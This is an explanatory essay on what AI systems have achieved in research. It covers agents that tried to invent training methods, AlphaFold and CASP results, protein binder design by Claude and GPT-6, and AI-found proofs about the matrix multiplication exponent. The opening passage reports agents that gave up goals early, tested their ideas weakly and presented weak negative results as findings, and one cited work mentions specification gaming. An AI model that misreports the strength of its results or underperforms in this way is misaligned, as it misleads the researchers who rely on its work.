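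The researchers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but the faults were plain. The agents did all the programming without help and proposed directions much like the researchers' own. They then rejected those ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. They dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half the money for model use unspent. AI reviewers found many of the faults that the researchers later found, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

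### A limit of the data or a shortage of search

One explanation is that a model trained on recorded methods can do little more than recombine them. Sol's reliance on existing methods fits this, as does a finding cited in *rTaste* (2026) that agents' ideas tend to stay close to the papers they start from. But the experts in TasteVal didn't invent anything either, so 40 hours of processor time may be too little for anyone to do so. A lack of ideas also can't explain why Fable 5.1 abandoned a method it knew, or why Opus 4.8 did a bad job of testing its ideas after thinking of much the same directions as the human authors.

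The other explanation is that invention takes many attempts and reliable feedback. Agents do find improvements when each attempt takes little compute. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that tried about 700 changes to a training program in two days and kept about 20, which together made training about 11% faster. Most such gains come from small adjustments. However, *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that a Fable model introduced a new idea in a contest to train an image classifier quickly, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted the training schedule. Runs in that contest take so little compute that each solution can be scored 200 times.

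Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because Epoch AI's agents had a measurable goal and 75 times as much processor time as a TasteVal run. They used some of that time to collect scores that were high by chance. *InnoGym* (Zhang et al.) found a similar weakness on 18 engineering and scientific tasks, where some agents produced novel approaches that were not robust enough to improve results much.

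The gap between choosing and inventing also comes partly from how the comparisons were set up. SDPO emerged as a success from many teams' attempts, whereas each agent worked alone. Nobody gave human teams the same 3,000 hours to see how many would invent something as good. The tests also used different models. Opus 4.8, whose papers the authors rejected, had a multiplier of 0.84 in TasteVal, so it had not clearly beaten the experts at choosing experiments either.

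Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time. They could give the same model ten or a hundred times as many independent attempts at inventing a withheld method. If it sometimes succeeded, the problem was too little search. If it only produced more variations on known recipes, it was more likely limited by what it had learned. In a stronger test, researchers would train a copy of the model by reinforcement learning on the results of its own experiments, without any new papers. If the copy became better at inventing methods, the original record could not have been the limit.

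Hints would help show where an attempt fails. The company Prime Intellect tells agents only that a better way to train a small language model exists. They start from a method that needs 3,290 training steps, while the latest claimed record is 2,600. Researchers could give some agents a one-sentence description of the better method and compare the results. The agents had lacked the idea if the description closed most of the gap, or the skill to develop it if the description made little difference.

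A test that withholds only one method is too small to settle any of these questions. *ResearchGym* (2026) is broader. It removes the central method from several conference papers but keeps the data and the scoring. Those papers date from 2025, so current models may already know the missing methods. Unpublished work avoids that problem, but each project's authors must be willing to share it and spend days judging the result.

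## AlphaFold and protein design

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, learned from results that biologists had already recorded. It ran no experiments of its own, whereas the agents that failed to invent a training method could run thousands of hours of them. AlphaFold became far more accurate than any earlier method at a problem that researchers had worked on since the 1970s.

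### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred of them. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters, with each letter standing for one of 20 common amino acids. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do, such as cutting up a sugar or binding a hormone. Biologists can easily read the sequence from the gene, but finding the shape can take months or years. They scatter X-rays off a crystal of the protein or photograph frozen copies with an electron microscope, a method called cryo-EM. Both methods yield a density map, a three-dimensional picture of where the protein's matter lies. An expert then uses software to fit the chain into the map, atom by atom.

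AlphaFold 2, the version that made the program famous, learned from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive that held about 170,000 of these expert-built structures in 2020. It also learned from databases of hundreds of millions of protein sequences from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. Nobody had measured the shapes of most of these proteins, but their sequences contain indirect evidence of them.

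### Evidence from paired mutations

Related species have slightly different versions of the same protein, which usually fold into nearly the same shape. Suppose two amino acids are far apart in the chain but touch in the folded protein, and one is positively charged and the other negatively charged. Their attraction helps hold the shape together. If a mutation made the negative one positive, the two would repel each other, and the organism might do badly unless a second mutation made the other one negative. Over millions of years, the two positions therefore tend to change together.

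Here are three positions from an invented protein in eight species. K stands for lysine, which is positively charged, and E stands for glutamate, which is negatively charged. A (alanine) and S (serine) are uncharged.

| Species | Position 12 | Position 30 | Position 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | A | E |
| 2 | K | S | E |
| 3 | K | A | E |
| 4 | K | S | E |
| 5 | E | A | K |
| 6 | E | S | K |
| 7 | E | A | K |
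| 8 | E | S | K |

Positions 12 and 47 always have opposite charges. One way to measure this is mutual information, which is the sum over all pairs of letters x and y of

p(x, y) × log₂[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))],

where p is the share of species with that letter or pair. For positions 12 and 47, K–E and E–K each have a share of 1/2, and each single letter also has a share of 1/2. Each pair contributes 1/2 × log₂ 2 = 1/2, for a total of 1 bit. For positions 12 and 30, all four combinations have a share of 1/4, which is what chance would give, so the total is 0. The likely contact is between 12 and 47, although 35 places in the chain separate them.

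The inference can be wrong. If species 1 to 4 descend from one ancestor and species 5 to 8 from another, each change may have happened only once, and the match could be a coincidence. Two positions can also vary together because both touch a third. Before AlphaFold, researchers wrote statistical corrections for such problems by hand. AlphaFold 2 learned from the PDB which sequence patterns go with which shapes.

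### How AlphaFold 2 builds a structure

Jumper and colleagues described the program in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021). Given a new sequence, it first searches the databases for related sequences and lines them up, as in the table above. It can also look up templates, which are known structures of similar proteins.

The network then works on two tables, one representing the aligned sequences and the other representing pairs of amino acids. The second table, called the pair representation, has a cell for every pair, so a protein with 100 amino acids needs a table of 10,000 cells. The numbers in each cell encode what the network has inferred about the pair, including how far apart the two amino acids probably are. In each of 48 successive blocks, the network uses patterns in the alignment to update the pair table, which affects how it processes the alignment.

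The cells also have to be consistent with one another. If amino acid 12 is 5 ångströms (Å) from amino acid 47, and 47 is 6 Å from 80, then 12 and 80 can't be more than 11 Å apart. (One ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, a little less than the length of a typical chemical bond.) The network adjusts each cell using the other two sides of every triangle it belongs to, which makes this consistency easier to learn.

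The structure module turns these tables into a shape. It treats each amino acid's part of the backbone as a small rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and turns them in eight rounds. It then sets the angles of the side chains that stick out from the backbone. The program feeds the result back into the network and repeats the process, usually three more times. This repetition, called recycling, lets the program correct errors in the shape.

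Training adjusted the weights to bring the predicted atom positions closer to those in the PDB. To supplement the limited supply of known structures, DeepMind used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences without known structures, and kept the predictions with the highest confidence. The researchers then trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of these and real structures, while hiding or altering parts of the input to make the task harder. Adding the predicted structures improved accuracy, although training on a model's own output can reinforce its mistakes.

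That step depended on a useful confidence score. AlphaFold 2 gives each amino acid a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which predicts how well its distances to nearby atoms will match the measured ones. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2026), by Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, reports a demanding test of such scores. The task was to pick the most accurate of about 8,040 predictions for each protein. On a scale from 0 to 1, the structure picked using AlphaFold 2's own scores was typically only 0.02 worse than the best available. The structure picked using the best methods from outside groups was typically about 0.05 worse. The language models tested on SciPredict, by contrast, could not distinguish their reliable forecasts from their unreliable ones.

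### The blind test of 2020

Researchers compare prediction methods in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since 1994. Experimenters supply the sequences of proteins whose structures they have not yet made public, so no program can have memorised the answers. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental structures.

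The usual score, GDT_TS, compares the backbones after lining up the two structures:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4,

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 Å of their experimental position, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. If 60% are within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 92% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is 83.

In 2020, AlphaFold 2 raised the median of the best scores for single proteins above 90. According to Jumper and colleagues, its median backbone error was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. Randolph recalls in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said AlphaFold 2 had "largely solved" the structure-prediction problem. Two of its creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

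CASP also compares machines with experts, because teams may adjust their predictions by hand or enter an automatic server. Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that methods with human input did better for much of CASP's history. In the 2024 round, CASP16, the best individual entry for single proteins came from a server. Specialists had built the server and put a lot of work into aligning the sequences, but expert judgement about a particular protein no longer gave the other teams an advantage.

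### What kind of record this was

AlphaFold's training data are codified knowledge, but they consist mostly of measurements rather than opinions. Biologists chose which proteins to study, but the proteins' shapes did not depend on their judgement. The sequences depend even less on human judgement, because they record which mutations organisms survived. Like Brahe's journal, these data could contain a regularity that the people who compiled them did not know. No biologist could have written rules for predicting a protein's shape from any sequence, so a program built from experts' rules, like MYCIN, could not have done what AlphaFold did.

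Unlike Kepler, AlphaFold doesn't express the regularity in a form that people can use. Researchers can get a protein's shape without learning why it folds that way. This matters to anyone who thinks science should explain things, but it doesn't affect the narrower test of who gives more accurate answers.

Each structure in the PDB is an expert's interpretation of a density map, not a pure measurement, and experts make mistakes, particularly where the map is blurred. AlphaFold was trained to reproduce these interpretations, so the ceiling argument might apply after all. If it does, AlphaFold should copy the experts' mistakes. But if the mistakes differ from structure to structure, a network that learns from all the structures could avoid most of the mistakes, much as the chess models avoided beginners' blunders. CASP16 provided a way to check whether AlphaFold copies the experts' mistakes.

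### Predictions that exposed experimental errors

For some targets, the assessor of cryo-EM structures in CASP16 had both the density maps and the structures that experimenters had built from them. For three targets, T1210, H1220 and T1257o, accurate predictions revealed apparent errors in the experimental structures. Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that the assessor suggested possible improvements to all three.

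Mulvaney's *CASP16 & Cryo-EM* (2024), a set of slides from the CASP16 conference, shows where some of these errors were. T1257 is part of the tail of phage T5 and consists of three copies of a chain with 1,263 amino acids. The experimenters' structure had a small error at one end of the chain, which arose during refinement, when software adjusts the atoms to improve their fit to the map. Predictions that fitted the map better drew attention to the error.

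Mulvaney compares the experimental and predicted structures of two short stretches in one chain of H1220. One stretch contains a phenylalanine, an amino acid with a ring-shaped side chain, at position 1590. Mulvaney marks five of the eight predictions listed for this stretch as having the side chain in the correct orientation. The prediction ranked highest for its overall backbone was not one of the five. The leading groups' first-choice predictions for this chain had GDT_TS scores of only 67 to 69, so predictions with large errors elsewhere could still be right about a detail that the experimenters had missed.

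When a prediction and an experimental structure disagree, neither can settle which is right. The density map can, because researchers compute it from the microscope images. A program works out the density each structure would produce and compares it with the map. One of the scores Mulvaney lists is based on an overlap coefficient. If aᵢ is the map's density at point i and bᵢ is the density expected from the structure, then

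overlap = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²).

Suppose the map has densities of 0, 1, 4, 1 and 0 at five points along a line. A predicted structure with an atom at the third point would produce the same five densities, so its overlap with the map is 18/18 = 1. An experimental structure with the atom one point to the right would produce densities of 0, 0, 1, 4 and 1, so its overlap is (4 + 4)/18 = 0.44. The atom therefore belongs at the predicted position. The real calculation covers many points in three dimensions, one short section of the chain at a time.

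This is strong evidence that a program can be more accurate than the record it learned from. AlphaFold-based methods trained on structures that experts had built, yet in these places they were more accurate than the experts, even though the experts had the map to work from. The usual CASP scoring would have penalized the predictions for differing from the experimental structure, because it treats that structure as the truth.

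The errors were small, though, and there were only three structures. Experimenters supplied 37 sets of cryo-EM data for CASP16, mostly for DNA and RNA. Kryshtafovych and colleagues also report similar minor corrections in other recent rounds. But experts who have measured a protein are still usually more accurate than a program that has only its sequence. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2024), Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with X-ray density maps of about a hundred proteins. The average correlation with the maps was 0.56 for the predictions and 0.86 for the experts' structures. Many predictions matched closely, but others bent the whole protein slightly or misplaced parts of the backbone and side chains, sometimes in regions where AlphaFold's confidence was very high.

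The map's independence will become more important. Mulvaney points out that microscopists now routinely start from AlphaFold's predictions when they interpret blurred maps, as they did for the nuclear pore, a huge assembly that controls what enters a cell's nucleus. If they accept a wrong prediction, it goes into the PDB and becomes training data for the next program. Keeping the raw maps lets someone find the mistake later.

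### Where the predictions fail

AlphaFold 2's predictions change little in response to single mutations, even though some of these mutations cause disease by disrupting a protein's shape. Buel and Walters (2022), in *Can AlphaFold2 predict the impact of missense mutations on structure?*, tested mutations known to disrupt small proteins, and the program still predicted roughly the normal shape. This is understandable because changing one letter of a protein's sequence leaves the hundreds of related sequences the program uses almost the same, and they all point to the normal shape. The PDB also contains few examples of proteins that fail to fold. However, in CASP15, held in 2022, several groups correctly predicted that a single mutation would make a protein's parts change places in a way nobody had seen before.

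The program also gives one shape at a time, while many proteins switch between several as they work. CASP16 had ten targets with more than one distinct shape. The assessors counted five as partial successes, but only one of these included an accurate prediction of a previously unknown shape. Mulvaney found that a group's five predictions for the same molecule tended to vary more in regions where the map was blurred, often because the molecule moves there. For three leading groups' predictions of the H1220 chain, map resolution accounted for 69% to 85% of this variation. Differences between static predictions may therefore indicate where a molecule moves.

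The structures of protein complexes, in which several proteins fit together, are harder to predict than those of single proteins. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30% of its targets as highly challenging, and each research team predicted only about a quarter of these correctly. Many of these complexes involved an antibody bound to the molecule it recognizes.

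AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also covers small molecules such as drugs. In CASP16, its median error in placing them was just over 1 Å, which Kryshtafovych and colleagues think is about what chemists need when choosing the next compound to make. The teams' predictions of how tightly the molecules bind were much worse. The best had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of only 0.42 with the measurements. If there are no ties, this means it put (1 + 0.42)/2 = 71% of pairs of molecules in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the teams the correct structures did not help, so bad structures were not the main problem.

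RNA, a relative of DNA that also folds into complicated shapes, was the clearest failure. CASP16 had 42 RNA targets. Almost all predictions were poor unless a related structure was available as a template, and neural networks did no better than older physics-based methods. The predictions usually got the standard pairing between RNA letters right but missed most of the unusual pairs. One target had six unusual pairs, and the closest prediction contained none of them.

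### Why progress slowed

The best scores for single proteins rose only slightly between 2020 and 2022, then hardly at all through 2024. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that at least one group got the overall fold right on every problem in this category, although irregular stretches and shapes that change on contact with another protein remained difficult. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the scores for most single proteins have stopped rising because the predictions are already about as close to the experimental structures as the accuracy of the experiments allows.

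That can't explain the other categories, which still have plenty of room to improve. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suspect a shortage of training data. The PDB added just 116 RNA-only structures in 2024, and no other category has as many examples as single proteins. They also acknowledge that RNA may be a harder problem, because its parts interact in different ways.

Antibodies suggest that the number of structures isn't the whole explanation. The body makes new antibodies within weeks, so an antibody and the virus it attacks have not evolved together over millions of years, and they lack the kind of paired mutations that reveal contacts within a protein. More antibody structures might help a network learn other clues, but would not supply this one. The CASP16 group that did best on such targets combined many AlphaFold runs with an older program that uses physical rules to test ways of fitting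 two proteins together. It still scored badly on three of eight targets, and nobody knows how much of its success came from the physical rules.

Extra computing power is less likely to help. For many CASP16 targets, one team gave all participants about 8,000 predictions made with AlphaFold. Some weaker groups improved, but the best results generally did not.

The OpenBind project could test the data explanation more directly. It aims, within five years, to determine 500,000 structures of proteins with small molecules attached. If predictions for unfamiliar drugs then improve much faster than those for RNA, where measurements remain scarce, a lack of data was probably the main limit on the drug predictions. If they don't, researchers will have to look for something missing from the method.

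For CASP17, in 2026, the organisers shifted attention to these weak areas. CASP (2026) created a separate category for antibodies and other immune proteins and asked for RNA without known relatives. In an early report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (2026), 毛 and 杨 write that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their answers. The report gives rankings but no accuracy scores, so it doesn't show whether the plateau has ended. Outside CASP, Callaway and Naddaf report in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (2026) on ESMFold2, which its developer, Biohub, says outperforms AlphaFold 3.

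### Binders designed with Claude

Protein designers start with a function and look for a protein that can perform it. A common function is binding, because many drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body and blocking it. The designer wants a new small protein, called a minibinder, that binds to a chosen target. A laboratory can then make the minibinder and test whether it binds.

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports on a campaign to design proteins that bind to 15 targets. Claude chose where on each target the protein should attach and then ran publicly available design programs. Some of these programs propose a backbone, others propose a sequence that should fold into it, and others predict whether the result will bind. Claude decided how to combine them, ran several rounds of improvement and selected 30 designs per target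 in each run. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins.

| Run | Limits on time and processors | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, all targets together | 48 hours, 12,500 processor hours in total | 22.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, all targets together | 48 hours, 12,500 processor hours in total | 26.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 24 hours, 2,500 processor hours per target | 35.1% |

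In total, 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound to their targets, including at least one design for 14 of the 15 targets. Some reports give a total of 1,440 designs, which probably includes a sixteenth target that Anthropic left out because its protein clumped together and gave unclear results. Four runs of 30 designs on that target would account for the difference of 120.

For at least six targets, the best designs bound tightly enough for Anthropic to class them as high-affinity. For at least four, they matched or beat the tightest binding previously reported. All 90 designs failed against maltose-binding protein, which has a smooth surface with little to grip. Only three worked against BBF-14, an artificial protein that researchers designed as a test.

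The closest comparison with people comes from a public competition run by Adaptyv Bio to design binders for the protein RBX1. Mythos Preview, working on that target alone, succeeded with 12 of its 30 designs, or 40%. The competitors' success rate was 3.7%, which would be about nine of their 245 designs. An average over all entrants is an easy standard to beat, but Mythos Preview's top-ranked design also outperformed the winning entry.

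The conditions weren't equal. Claude had a large computing budget and could search the internet for what had worked before, although Anthropic told it to check that its designs were original. To limit the advantage of searching, Anthropic included two targets from Adaptyv Bio's most recent competitions. Claude found binders for both, and maltose-binding protein was the only target on which it failed completely. Anthropic also compares Claude's overall results with a typical success rate of 10% to 15%, but that rate comes from a database of other people's projects, many on other targets. Because some targets are much easier than others, the comparison is weak evidence of skill.

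It is also hard to say how much Claude added to the tools it ran. The specialised programs generated the backbones and sequences and predicted which would bind. They had learned protein shapes from the same kind of measurements that trained AlphaFold. People wrote the 30,000-token prompt on how to design proteins. Claude replaced the expert who normally spends days or weeks choosing settings, running the programs and discarding bad candidates.

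The runs offer some evidence that these choices mattered. Opus 4.8 found binders for TNFα, an inflammation protein that several expert groups had struggled with, while Mythos Preview had access to the same programs and found none. Anthropic doesn't know why, and the difference could be luck. The success rate was higher in the run that handled one target at a time, but the reason is also unclear, because that run allowed more than twice as much processor time per target and included two extra targets.

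Researchers could measure Claude's contribution by giving the same programs and computing budget to Claude, to experienced protein designers, and to a fixed script that always runs the programs in the same order. If the script did nearly as well as Claude, most of the credit would belong to the specialised programs.

### Shapes designed by GPT-6

OpenAI gave its language models more of the design work. In November 2026, its *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the models can design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing ordinary code. For one target, according to *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the model first suggested how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote a program to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that fit.

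In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binders for five targets. Specialised programs then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The protein company Onava made 322 of them, and 35 bound (10.9%). *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, lists 18 successes for IL-17A (more than half of the total), eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA.

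| Part of the work | Claude's campaign | GPT-6.2's small binders |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the shape | Specialised programs run by Claude | GPT-6.2, with its own code |
| Writing the sequence | Specialised programs run by Claude | Specialised programs |
| Choosing what to test | Claude, using specialised programs | Specialised programs |
| Designs that bound | 354 of 1,320 (27%) | 35 of 322 (10.9%) |
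| Comparison | Competition entries and past projects | An earlier specialised program |

The lower percentage doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 is the worse designer, because it did a harder part of the job itself and the two campaigns used different sets of targets. OpenAI's experiment also gives better evidence of what a general language model can contribute, because the shapes came from the model. But nobody asked human designers to work on the same five targets. 凤凰网 compares the result with the 19% success rate in the original paper on RFdiffusion, which also used a different set of targets. RFdiffusion is a specialised program for designing protein shapes.

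In a second experiment, the models rewrote sequences in antibodies that already worked. Of 182 new versions of the loops that attach to a target, 128 still bound it (70%), as did 179 of 272 redesigned antibody fragments (66%). These rates are much higher than those for minibinders, which are designed from scratch, because the models started from a shape known to bind.

On MotifBench, a computational test of designing proteins around a specified fragment, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. No laboratory has tested these designs. OpenAI acknowledges that some benchmark answers may have been in the models' training data.

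OpenAI also lists predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence as a weakness. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested 12 programming agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on this task. The agents had to predict CASP16 structures within a time limit and without specialised neural networks such as AlphaFold. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5.2, had an average GDT_TS of 56.9 when it could search databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it could not. With the databases, agents scored nearly as high as AlphaFold 3 on proteins that had a close template. On proteins without a template, they scored less than half as high as AlphaFold 3.

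So most of the agents' success came from finding a similar protein and adapting its structure. AlphaFold's training on measured structures gave it an ability that the language models had not learned from text, or at least could not turn into a working program in the time allowed. The agents also had trouble identifying their best attempts, because the standard physics software they used to choose the better of two did barely better than chance.

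## Mathematical problems solved by AI

Mathematicians start from a short list of axioms, such as the rule that every whole number has a next one, and derive further statements by fixed rules of logic. A machine given them therefore needs no new observations to prove statements that the mathematicians who wrote down the axioms did not. AlphaFold, by contrast, learned from about 170,000 measured protein structures, and it still does badly where measurements are scarce.

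The hard part is finding the proof. If each step offers 30 sensible continuations, there are about 590 trillion ten-step arguments, and proofs of famous theorems are far longer. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any workable set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some statements that nobody can prove or disprove from them, so a search may also never end. The mathematical literature helps because it records which definitions and methods have worked before.

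### How a program checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. For example, a Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even starts by defining an even number as one that equals 2k for some whole number k. It then takes two even numbers, 2k and 2m, and shows that their sum is 2(k + m), which fits the definition. A small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step is missing. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, if the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms no matter how the proof was found.

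The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its readers think it means. In Lean, for example, dividing by zero gives zero, so a carelessly written statement about fractions can be true only because of that convention. Someone who understands the subject still has to read the statement and its definitions, but not the proof.

### Rewards from a proof checker

A checker's results can also be used to train a model. Suppose a model attempts a theorem 64 times and Lean accepts two of the attempts. A common reinforcement learning method gives each accepted attempt a reward of 1 and each failure 0, then subtracts the group's average, about 0.03. The two proofs score 0.97 and the failures score −0.03, so training makes the moves in the successful proofs much more likely. No person wrote or judged those proofs. AlphaProof's hundred million machine-made proofs similarly came from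 work with a formal proving system.

If all 64 attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. But an AI system for mathematics can make its own easier exercises, such as special cases of the theorem or intermediate statements (lemmas) that would help prove it.

Checking lemmas separately also makes a search far shorter. Suppose a proof needs five lemmas, and the model proves each one in 1 attempt out of 100. The chance of getting all five right at once is 1 in 10 billion. If a checker confirms each lemma separately, the model can keep the ones it has proved and work on the rest, which takes an average of 500 attempts at individual lemmas. Verma's small models mostly got better at choosing among solutions they could already find, but a system that keeps its rare successes can build on them.

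Several systems combine a language model with automatic checks in this way. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes an agent that proposes proof strategies and has Lean verify each step. The agent solved nine open problems associated with Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician famous for posing them. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, instead scores candidate programs numerically and keeps the best. Mathematicians tried it on 67 problems in 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). It slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short for eight. One of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, thought an expert could have obtained any one of those results in a few months.

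The results of 2026 were much larger, and some of the models behind them used Lean only at the end. For ten results in August, OpenAI's model found the arguments, people used it to write them up, and it then translated them into Lean. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at its public prices.

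A larger release followed on 6 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups. If each group answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an "internal frontier model". That description doesn't show how much of the model's ability came from reinforcement learning and how much from reading.

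By late November, OpenAI had translated about 42% of this collection's main results into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, according to 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026). OpenAI had also withdrawn three algebraic geometry papers, none of which had a Lean proof, because of a sign error.

### Seven multiplications instead of eight

One result in the collection concerns matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Computers multiply them constantly, for example when they run neural networks. If one matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and another has rows (e, f) and (g, h), their product has rows

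(ae + bg, af + bh) and (ce + dg, cf + dh).

Calculating this directly takes eight multiplications. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

- M₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- M₂ = (c + d)e
- M₃ = a(f − h)
- M₄ = d(g − e)
- M₅ = (a + b)h
- M₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- M₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The rows of the product are then

(M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇, M₃ + M₅) and (M₂ + M₄, M₁ − M₂ + M₃ + M₆).

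For example, M₃ + M₅ = af − ah + ah + bh, which is af + bh, as required.

Strassen's method uses more additions, but it saves more multiplications as the matrices get larger. The letters can stand for blocks of numbers instead of single numbers, so a four-by-four matrix becomes a two-by-two matrix of blocks. Multiplying two such matrices takes seven block multiplications, each of which takes seven multiplications of numbers, for 49 instead of 64. For matrices with n rows and columns, the number of operations grows roughly as n to the power log₂7, or about 2.81, compared with n³ for the direct method. The extra additions don't change this exponent, because adding two matrices takes only n² operations.

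The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as a power of n. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω (omega), is the lowest power that any method can reach or come arbitrarily close to. It can't be below 2, since the product has n² entries. Over five decades, researchers lowered the best known upper limit on ω to about 2.37, but progress became extremely slow. The last two improvements listed in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) reached 2.371339 and then 2.371177.

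| Method or bound | Exponent | Growth in work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 7 times |
| Best bound before OpenAI's | 2.371177 | 5.17 times |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 4.76 times |
| Lowest conceivable | 2 | 4 times |

### How the exponent fell to 9/4

OpenAI's model lowered the limit to 2.258 in late September 2026, then to 9/4, or 2.25, in a paper dated 2 October. The proof used a theory that Strassen published in 1988 for comparing calculations of this kind. The proof showed that faster methods must exist but did not give one. The computer scientist Rafael Pass then generalised one construction from the proof and used it to build an explicit algorithm.

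Pass's version starts with a trick for multiplying one polynomial by several others. Suppose A = 1 + 2z, and someone wants 3A, 4A and 5A. Instead of three multiplications, two are enough:

- A × (3 − 4z) = 3 + 2z − 8z²
- A × (4 − 5z) = 4 + 3z − 10z²

Multiplying the second result by z and adding it to the first gives 3 + 6z − 5z² − 10z³. The terms involving 4A cancel, which leaves 3A − 5z²A. The first two terms are therefore 3A, and the last two give 5A. Subtracting the first product from 3A gives 4zA, and so 4A.

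So far this saves nothing, because each multiplier now has two coefficients instead of one. But with more and longer polynomials, the sum contains a stretch of zeros between the first product and the last, and part of another product fits into it. In general, c multiplications then give c + 2 results. In the case Pass works through, the inputs become longer by a factor of 1 + 3/c, while the number of results grows by a factor of 1 + 2/c. Repeating the trick in many variables, and along all three dimensions of a matrix product, gives a method with an exponent as close as anyone likes to

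(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

At c = 10 the expression equals 2.367, already below the previous record. It falls to 2.261 at c = 100 and 2.251 at c = 1,000. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the expression approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

The algorithm is useless in practice, because it saves work only on impossibly large matrices. But its simplicity matters for judging what the model achieved. The idea needed no new data or equipment, and specialists who had studied the problem for decades had missed it. Once they saw it, they could use it within weeks. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) also gave an explicit method, three days before Pass. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) lists further human proofs, including one by Alimzhan Amanov,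 Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam, who also showed that this type of argument can't prove an exponent below 9/4.

### Why no method can do better

A different type of argument might still have shown that ω equals 2, but on 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page proof that ω is exactly 9/4.

The proof assumes that a faster method exists, with an exponent below 9/4, and derives a contradiction. It uses networks of small components, each connected to at most three bits, that test whether all the words in a list are different. The faster method would make it possible to compress such a network repeatedly, until it was smaller than OpenAI's companion papers prove is possible.

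The theorem also shows that, for every n, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting multiplications by fixed numbers. For n = 1,024 the minimum is about 3 million, while Strassen's method uses 282 million and the direct method about 1.07 billion. The Lean proof confirms the exponent for methods that don't use division. Strassen showed in 1973 that division makes no difference to the exponent over infinite number systems, such as ordinary fractions.

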